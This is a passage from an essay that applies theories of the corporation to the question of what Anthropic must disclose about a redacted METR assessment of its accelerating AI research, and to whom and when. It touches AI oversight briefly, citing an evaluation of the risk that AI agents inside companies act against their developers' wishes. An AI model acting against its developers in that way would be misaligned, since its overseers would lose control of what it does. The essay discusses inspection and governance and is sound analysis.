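Concession theorists would start from the state's right to inspect what it has created. Delaware gave Anthropic its legal powers, and Anthropic accepted them under a charter that commits it to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Someone acting for the state must be able to check whether the company is doing so. Judging whether development is responsible requires knowing how fast it is going and what might slow it down, so the state is entitled to see METR's full assessment.

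Anthropic's reason for the redactions does not apply to officials, who don't build rival models. Anthropic could keep the redactions in the published version but would have to give the state an unredacted copy. The East India Company's directors had to send ministers every dispatch from India as soon as it arrived, and a similar rule would have given officials Anthropic's private estimate in August.

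American courts let the government demand a company's records if it specifies which ones it wants and has a reason. METR's list of what it could not describe would help officials meet the first condition by giving them a rough idea of what to request. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any assessment, but suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the redacted material.

It is less clear which government should require the disclosure. Delaware issued Anthropic's charter, but it would need to hire experts to interpret a forecast of AI progress. Congress could find those experts more easily, although it did not create the company. Justice Brewer raised the same problem in *Hale v. Henkel*, and concession theory still does not adequately resolve it.

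Ciepley favours wider protection for whistleblowers, which would let an Anthropic researcher who believed that a redaction concealed a danger take the original page to an independent inspector. A citizens' panel like those Claassen has proposed would need METR's findings in plain language, and its members might have to promise to keep the rest secret. Neither has written that a company must give such an assessment to the state, but that requirement follows from their work.

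### Investors

Contract theory implies the duty that Anthropic came closest to fulfilling. Under this theory, a company owes people what it has agreed to give them, and investors need reliable information before they agree to a price for its shares. Jensen and Meckling expected managers to accept audits willingly, because investors pay less for shares in a company whose claims they cannot check. Before anyone buys shares, then, Anthropic should disclose anything it knows that would change their price.

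The acceleration would affect the share price. In his commentary on the S-1, Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as having AI build better AI, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it cannot do this. A shareholder may therefore welcome a figure that alarms a safety researcher. But the company may also have to spend more on precautions once it has met its threshold, which a shareholder would want to know.

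Suppose a pension fund is considering buying $50 million of Anthropic's shares. Its managers need to know roughly how fast the models are improving, how sure the company is, and what it plans to do about the threshold. They have no use for the methods behind the improvement, and if Anthropic published those, rivals could copy them and the fund's shares would lose value. The fund would therefore want Anthropic to keep them secret, so contract theorists would largely accept the redactions.

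They would also have little to say about the August report. Anthropic had not yet offered shares to the public, so the report's cautious wording could not have misled ordinary investors. Anthropic's safety policy is a promise of a kind, but the company can rewrite it, and the public gave nothing in exchange. A contract theorist could still support a law requiring AI companies to warn the public, because people at risk from a model had no chance to bargain over it. That law would be ordinary regulation and would also apply to a partnership that built AI models.

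### The guardians of Anthropic's purpose

Real entity theorists think a board should serve the purpose that a group has set itself. The firm would therefore have to disclose enough for whoever guards that purpose to tell whether the board is keeping to it. At Anthropic, that guardian is mainly the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Gierke, Maitland and Singer did not draw this conclusion about disclosure, but their theory makes little sense without it, because a group cannot hold on to its purpose if its guardians don't know what the board is doing.

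The trustees would need more than METR's full assessment. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic stopped that check before METR had reached a conclusion. This division is one of the most useful facts a trustee could have, because a company that describes itself as cautious but devotes very little computing power to safety has moved away from its purpose. The trustees should have the figure while they can still object, before the directors approve the next large training run.

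Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company allocates computing power, how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its AI agents. The company also plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside it, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could check for the trustees what METR was unable to check.

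Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees would also need an adviser who could explain what the figures mean.

The redacted material could be withheld from everyone outside the group. Anthropic's purpose is to benefit humanity, but that does not make everyone a member. Similarly, a lifeboat charity exists to help people in trouble at sea, but this does not entitle them to read its board papers.

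### Staff

Anderson's theory is the strictest about secrecy in general, but it barely applies to METR's evidence, which measures how quickly a model's test scores are rising. She objects specifically to secret orders and secret reasons for punishment.

Anthropic's staff do have a claim to some related information. If the company will bar an engineer from discussing its speed outside work, it should tell her before she takes the job exactly what the rule covers, why it exists, and who can review it if she thinks it goes too far.

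Staff have a further claim if the company's plans will change their work. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and internal systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Suppose one of the redacted forecasts is that Claude will be able to do most of the current work of the company's junior engineers within a year. If the engineers learned of this only when they were dismissed, it would be too late for them to give useful input on how Anthropic should handle it. Anthropic could show the forecast in confidence to a few people elected by the staff, as Dale could with its plan to buy a rival.

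A right for workers to see forecasts of automation is an inference from Anderson's argument for giving workers a voice and González-Ricoy's argument for giving them advance notice. The right would not extend to the public, so Anthropic could still keep the forecasts out of METR's published assessment.

### People who bear the risk

Most people who could be harmed by faster AI progress do not take orders from Anthropic. Under the narrow test of when a company governs outsiders, Anthropic therefore owes them no account of its research. Users whose accounts Anthropic suspends can ask for the rule it applied and the evidence it used, but METR's figures would not help them.

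A duty to people at risk must rest on Cohen's older and broader idea that large owners owe the public something because of what they control. Neither he nor Berle wrote about companies that do risky research, but their reasoning extends fairly easily to such companies. Nobody can move out of reach of a dangerous AI model, and no individual can make Anthropic slow down. Legislators can, but only if they learn of a danger before it does harm. Anthropic would therefore have to give its evidence of danger to a regulator or a legislative committee, and tell the public what it concluded and how it plans to deal with the risk.

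Timing is the most demanding part of this duty. If a regulator takes six months to write a safety rule and Anthropic works at twice its former speed, the company will make what used to be a year's progress before the rule is ready. Brinsa argues that once models help to build their successors, oversight either happens or doesn't in the time between an advance inside a company and its disclosure. The company should therefore tell the regulator when it expects to cross a threshold, since a warning afterwards leaves even less time to act.

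Anthropic could keep the redactions in what it publishes, but it would have to show the regulator the full text. Concession theory gives the same result, but the reason here would apply equally if Anthropic were a partnership.

### A public argument

Political CSR sets a stricter standard for Anthropic than the other theories do. The company decides for itself when progress is fast enough to need extra precautions, and in September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Setting safety limits and proposing how fast an industry should move are tasks for legislatures. According to Palazzo and Scherer, a company that takes on such tasks has to justify itself in public debate. People need the evidence during that debate to test the company's arguments.

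The missing evidence would be particularly useful because experts disagree about what it means. METR's own team was not unanimous, and METR noted that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. More readers might have settled some of those disagreements or noticed something that both METR and Anthropic missed.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted text, shows how much an outsider can do with a single published number. A model's overall capability depends on the computing power used in training and on the quality of the methods. If capability improves twice as fast while computing power grows at its usual rate, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Improving methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work has sped up, it must have sped up by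 the square of the improvement, which gives:

- 2 × 2 = 4 times at the low end;
- 3 × 3 = 9 times at the high end.

Cotra then accounts for good ideas getting harder to find, and gets about ten times. That is close to the 12 times Anthropic's staff guessed, but the estimate depends mostly on the assumption that work and experiments matter equally. Anthropic has data that would help test that assumption, and outsiders don't.

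A supporter of political CSR would object even more to the August report. The sentence in which Anthropic admitted that it might already exceed a factor of two contains no method and would not help a rival build a better model. The reasons for hiding technical measures do not justify telling the public less about the company's doubts than it told METR. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that wording would not have revealed any technical details.

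Moriarty and Hussain would also object to how Anthropic made the redactions. In their terms, Anthropic is a functionary, which must account for what it does, yet it alone decided what the people judging it could read. They would presumably give that decision to somebody else. Under political CSR, then, the redactions were unacceptable as made. Some might be acceptable if an independent reviewer examined each one, published the reason for it and set a date for releasing the text.

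### The duties side by side

None of these theorists wrote about Anthropic or METR. The last column contains what they wrote or what a court held, and the other columns are inferences from it.

| Theory | Who must be told | What | How soon | Could the redactions stand? | What the theorists wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | The state, or citizens acting for it | The full assessment | When the company makes its own estimate | In public, yes; before officials, no | A legislature may investigate the companies it charters (*Hale v. Henkel*); whistleblowers need wider protection (Ciepley); citizens' panels could judge companies (Claassen) |
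| Contract | People who may buy shares | The speed, how certain it is and what the threshold will cost | Before they pay | Yes | Managers have reason to accept audits (Jensen and Meckling) |
| Real entity | The Trust and the directors | The full assessment and the split of computing power | Before the next large training run | Against outsiders, yes; against the Trust, no | A group has a purpose of its own (Gierke, Maitland); nothing on this kind of disclosure |
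| Private government | Staff or their representatives | Limits on what they may say, and forecasts that affect their jobs | Before they take the job, and before plans are final | In public, yes; job forecasts must reach elected staff | Workers need a voice (Anderson); they need public rules and advance notice (González-Ricoy) |
| Power over outsiders | A regulator, with a summary for the public | The evidence, the conclusion and the planned precautions | Before the company crosses a threshold | In public, yes; before the regulator, no | Large owners can have positive duties to the public (Cohen) |
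| Political CSR | Everyone affected | The evidence, the company's doubts and its reasons | While the debate is open | Only item by item, after an independent review | Companies with public tasks must justify themselves in public debate (Palazzo and Scherer) |

Only political CSR gives the general public a claim to the evidence itself. Concession theory and the theory of power over outsiders would require Anthropic to give it to officials, which would be enough to end the company's sole control over who reads it.

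### Helping rivals

Anthropic's best argument for the redactions is that publishing the evidence would speed up the whole industry, which Amodei wants to avoid. Suppose one of the redacted pages shows that a certain kind of training improves models three times as much per dollar as the usual kind. A rival could move its budget to that kind of training right away, without seeing any code. Even a page on bottlenecks might help a rival, because a company that learns what does not hold Anthropic back can stop spending money on it.

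But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead, as McCandlish acknowledged when he called the details commercially sensitive. A company that gains commercially from secrecy is a poor judge of whether the secrecy is good for everyone else. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) provides a better model. Anthropic showed METR both the complete and the redacted drafts of that earlier report, and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. In 2026 METR recorded Anthropic's reason but did not endorse it, so the public does not know whether an outsider who read the redacted text thought it needed to be secret.

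The risk that rivals would learn from the evidence is an argument against publishing it, but confidential inspection avoids most of that risk. Anthropic has already shown the evidence to METR, and as far as anyone knows, no rival learned anything as a result.

Anthropic could also release some of the evidence later. It now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, so a method that gives it a lead in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later. If it had to release each redacted passage after twelve months, unless an independent reviewer agreed to an extension, historians and other researchers could check whether METR had read the evidence correctly. The release would come too late for people making decisions about AI in 2026, but they would learn from it how far to trust METR the next time.

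A published summary informs the public immediately and reveals very little to rivals, but readers have to trust whoever wrote it. In February 2026 Anthropic published an argument that there was very little risk of its models automating research in a catastrophic way. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An ordinary reader of the summary could not have discovered this, so someone who has seen the original data needs to check such summaries.

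### Security

A serious objection to inspection is that each additional inspector might leak a secret or lose a laptop. A stolen forecast could help a rival, and stolen details of a company's defences could help someone steal its models. METR uses six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information restricted to a small group of its own staff (METR, 2026).

Inspectors can also do a lot without access to the most dangerous material. For the November assessment, METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Confidential material would be harder to protect in a legislature than at METR, because a legislature's members change and some talk to reporters. But the legislature could appoint a small committee to read the evidence in a secure room, as legislatures do with military secrets.

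### The only open firm

Anthropic invited METR in, and newspapers reported that Anthropic was speeding up just as it prepared to sell shares. A rival that invited nobody avoided such headlines. If the public punishes whichever company reveals most, other companies will learn to reveal less and may even stop looking for bad news. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR has acknowledged this danger in a note on what AI companies should disclose, and suggested that companies could share different amounts with governments, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries.

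The obvious answer is to inspect every leading company in the same way, and there is some evidence that this could work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents inside these companies acting against their developers' wishes. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Altman has also supported the idea of independent evaluators having access like an employee's.

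These inspections still depend on the companies' permission. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but gets free use of its models, and it has admitted that criticising redactions could cost it access in future. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague review that person's work. Although METR was open about all this, it had no way to stop Anthropic from refusing requests or dropping the check on computing power.

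Parliament faced much the same problem with the East India Company until it gave the Board of Control the right to see all the Company's papers. An AI inspector with a similar right would not need companies to invite it back, and no company could gain by refusing to let it in. The inspector could give officials the full evidence and give the public a summary, with a list of what it had withheld, why, and when it would release it. A strict supporter of political CSR would still object, fairly, that most people could not test the evidence for themselves. But publishing everything at once could speed up the race that the debate is about.

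### What present rules ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires some of the disclosure to the state that concession theory would. Large AI developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly send a state office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows and keep the original text for five years. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours. Neither reporting deadline would have applied to what METR found, because a company doubling its speed is not an incident.

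The Illinois law, SB 315, comes closer to confidential inspection because it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. But at its present speed, Anthropic would make as much progress between audits as it used to make in two years. The White House Accord is voluntary, but it could bring in auditors sooner. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by the end of the month. None of the three state laws requires a company to show its staff a forecast about their jobs, or to publish its evidence while people are still arguing about how fast AI should advance.
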